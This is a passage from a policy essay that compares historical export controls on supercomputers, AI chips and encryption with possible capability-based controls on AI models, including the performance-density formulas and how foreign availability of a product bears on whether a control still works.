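However, a cluster was an imperfect substitute for a supercomputer. Officials at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that clusters were harder to run than to build. Without a vendor's software, operators had to schedule hundreds of separate problems and move the data between machines by hand. The handovers again added labour, but they didn't prevent anyone from using a cluster.

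The Bush administration and GAO drew opposite conclusions from the same facts. The administration raised the ceiling to 190,000 Mtops in 2002, citing clusters and a forecast that fast machines based on Intel's Itanium chips would soon flood the market, according to IT World Canada's *GAO: Tighten U.S. supercomputer export restrictions*. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found the increase inadequately justified. In 2000, GAO had asked for an expert panel to look for better computer controls rather than for an end to controls. It also wanted the Defense Department to work out what countermeasures the US needed against adversaries who already had the computing power.

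The episode mostly counts against the capability density view. Officials had treated concentrated computing power as the danger, but buyers obtained the same power by assembling dispersed parts. However, the machines in a cluster all do the same kind of work, on problems that can be split into parts and solved in parallel. AISLE's mixture of cheap models resembles a cluster because the models all searched for flaws at once. A network attack is much less similar, because each step depends on the last and may need a different skill.

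### Performance density in the 2023 chip rule

In 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) says officials had since learned that some uncontrolled chips could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted ones. They were also concerned that buyers could get around the controls by "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips" and combining them.

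The 2023 rule uses two measures. The first is total processing performance:

total processing performance = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of trillions of multiply-and-add steps that the chip can theoretically perform each second. The 2 is there because each step counts as two operations, and the bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. A chip that performs 150 trillion steps a second on 16-bit numbers has a total of 2 × 150 × 16, or 4,800. If a chip has several processing units, their totals are added together. The second measure relates this total to the size of the chip:

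performance density = total processing performance ÷ chip area in square millimetres

The area includes only logic circuits made with modern, non-planar transistors, so a designer cannot lower the density by adding a separate piece of silicon with older transistors.

The strictest category covers any chip with a total of at least 4,800, or with a total of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. A second, weaker category covers chips with a total from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, and chips with a total of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. An exporter of these chips to China could notify BIS and wait 25 days to see whether it objected. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres were exempt if their total was below 4,800, which excluded many consumer products from the controls.

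Suppose a company wants to sell 4,800 units of performance for data centres, and a single chip of 800 square millimetres could provide it. The company could divide the work in several ways:

| Design | Total per chip | Area per chip | Density | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chip | 4,800 | 800 mm² | 6.0 | Strictest |
| Two chips | 2,400 | 400 mm² | 6.0 | Strictest |
| Three chips | 1,600 | 267 mm² | 6.0 | Strictest |
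| Two larger chips | 2,400 | 800 mm² | 3.0 | Second |
| Three larger chips | 1,600 | 550 mm² | 2.9 | Neither |
| Four chips | 1,200 | 200 mm² | 6.0 | Neither |

A limit on total performance alone would have caught only the first design. The density test also catches the next two, which leaves the company with designs that use either twice as much silicon or more chips. BIS had made evasion more expensive and awkward, though still possible.

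Performance density measures how much a chip can do for its size, so its counterpart in AI is capability per parameter rather than capability density. A rule for models on the same principle would restrict small models that were unusually able for their size, on the assumption that people would combine them. That is nearly the opposite of a capability density rule, which would restrict one model because it has many abilities. BIS wrote that the smaller chips, once combined, would be "equally powerful", whereas the argument for capability density depends on separate models being less effective together than one model with all their abilities.

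Such a rule would also work less well for models than for chips. Combining chips increases performance fairly predictably on work that can be divided among them, but ten models that each fail at the same step may still fail at it when combined. A chip's area is also fixed when it leaves the factory, whereas a developer can compress a model into a smaller file or leave most of its parameters unused for any one token.

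### What has happened to the chip limits

The government has since relaxed its policy on some chips far above the 2023 limit. In December 2025, President Trump announced that he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and a comparable AMD chip to China in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government, as JD Supra reports. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) then stopped presuming that it would refuse applications for chips with a total performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and now reviews them case by case. The new performance limit is more than four times the 2023 one, and the new rule does not depend on density.

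Exporters still need a licence. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips first, and the Chinese buyer must screen its own customers. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that BIS still presumes it will refuse applications to send the same chips to China from a third country.

The old limit still served a purpose despite competition from foreign chips. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* reports that American companies accounted for 96% of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, while Huawei's share was small. BIS gave American leadership in AI as its reason for the change. Officials can therefore move a threshold because they want the sales, even when there is little technical reason to do so.

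Like other goods, chips are also hard to control once they change hands. American Action Forum says smuggled chips continue to reach banned countries, mainly because officials cannot track them at scale. It expects export controls to slow China's progress but not stop it, and says the Cold War controls had the same effect.

### Encryption and the argument from foreign supply

Encryption is the closest precedent for controlling software on the basis of its capabilities. Under current export rules, the US government still controls encryption software "because of its functional capacity", rather than any information it contains. Until the end of 1996, US law treated many commercial encryption products as munitions. President Clinton then moved them to the Commerce Department's list, which covers goods with both civilian and military uses.

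American companies complained that foreign competitors were selling similar products and that anyone could read about the underlying mathematics. Online commerce also needed strong encryption. Under these pressures, the Commerce Department relaxed the controls substantially in January 2000. It did so again that October in the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), after the European Union had eased its own rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption Simplification* (2008) later brought the treatment of encryption closer to that of other goods.

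Some controls remain, but they depend more on the type of product than on how strong its encryption is. Mass-market encryption software is exempt from the main controls once its maker has classified it properly. Some other products qualify for exemptions partly because they use only published or commercial encryption standards, so whether a method is already public affects how those products are controlled.

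A rule for AI models could do something similar by exempting abilities that published weights already provide. As a partial precedent, Reddie notes that open-weight models have not been subject to an export-control entry for AI technology that BIS does not currently enforce. But encryption is a much better guide to open weights than to models accessed through an API, because the maker of an encryption program could not take back a copy once it was abroad.

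### What the law says about foreign availability

Export law has a formal procedure for the argument that a control is useless because foreigners sell the same thing. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*, which was still in force in mid-2026, sets four tests:

- The country in question makes the item itself or can get it from a third country.
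- The source is outside the United States.
- There is enough of the item to make the American control ineffective.
- Its quality is comparable, taking into account its function, performance and ease of maintenance, among other things.

A company can ask for an assessment at any time, and the Commerce Secretary then has four months to decide. If the item passes all four tests, the Secretary must normally lift the control or grant the licence. But the President can keep the control on national security grounds, and must then negotiate with the foreign governments concerned to cut off the supply.

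The procedure covers only items controlled for "national security", one of several formal categories in export law. The 2023 chip limits belong to a different category, "regional stability", so a chip company cannot use the procedure to challenge them. The procedure also excludes the encryption products that Clinton moved off the munitions list. Companies therefore had no right to a formal review of the encryption controls, and foreign supply helped to loosen them through political argument instead.

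The procedure probably did not bind the June 2026 order either, because Lutnick relied on a rule about military-intelligence users and did not add the models to a list of items controlled for national security. A lawyer might still argue that the order should count because it served a national security purpose, but winning that argument would have been of little practical use. Lutnick, as Secretary, would have made the decision himself and had four months to respond, while the order lasted 18 days.

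The four tests help sort the arguments people made in June. GPT-5.5 would not have counted, because its source is American. Kimi 2.7 would have passed the test of source, and its supply was ample because anyone can copy open weights, so the dispute would have been about quality. Kimi could perhaps match the code reviews that the bypass released from Fable 5, but no open-weight model in June had matched Mythos 5 on long attacks. By December, Kimi K3.1 Pro had a much better claim to comparable quality. If the President had then overridden the finding, the required negotiations could not have removed copies that people had already downloaded.

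BIS does not seem to have kept the procedure up to date. The procedure still lists Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which are now NATO allies, as "controlled countries", and provides for consultation with members of a Cold War export-control group that dissolved in 1994.

### Where a callable model differs

Reddie thinks that regulating access to a hosted capability may be harder than regulating goods or software, but the supercomputer record suggests that it is easier in one respect. Exporters had little control over a computer after selling it. American inspectors could sometimes visit to confirm that it was where the buyer said it was, but GAO noted that this did not show how the buyer used it, and China had not allowed all such visits. The provider of a hosted model can monitor its use and withdraw it. Resale also made computers hard to control after a couple of years, while a hosted model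 stays on its provider's servers unless someone steals it.

This changes the lower bound in Goodman and colleagues' framework. For a callable model, the bound depends mainly on what others have released, especially the best open-weight models. Experience with clusters suggests that officials should measure the best system someone could assemble from open models and tools, not just the best single model. A capability density threshold would be defensible only above that system's level, which nobody has yet measured well.

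The bounds also move faster than they did in the 1990s. Suppose a dangerous project needs a score of 80 on some test, and the best open system scores 60 and gains 5 points a month. Officials can defend a threshold between those scores for only four months. If they reviewed it once a year, as Goodman and colleagues advised for computers, it would be out of date for the remaining eight months. Reviewing the threshold after each major open model release would suit AI better than following a fixed schedule.

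A chip's maker can print its performance on a data sheet, whereas a model's performance depends on its tools, its computing budget and the skill of the person using it. Computers that buyers could upgrade after delivery raised a milder version of this problem. People who worked on the Stanford study, among others, told GAO that the government could judge each machine by the highest speed it could reach, not by how it was set up when it left the country. For a model, that would mean testing it with the best scaffold and the largest budget a likely attacker could afford. This would be harder than rating a computer, because a model's developer cannot know in advance how good other people's scaffolds will become, while a computer's maker knew how many processors would fit in the cabinet.
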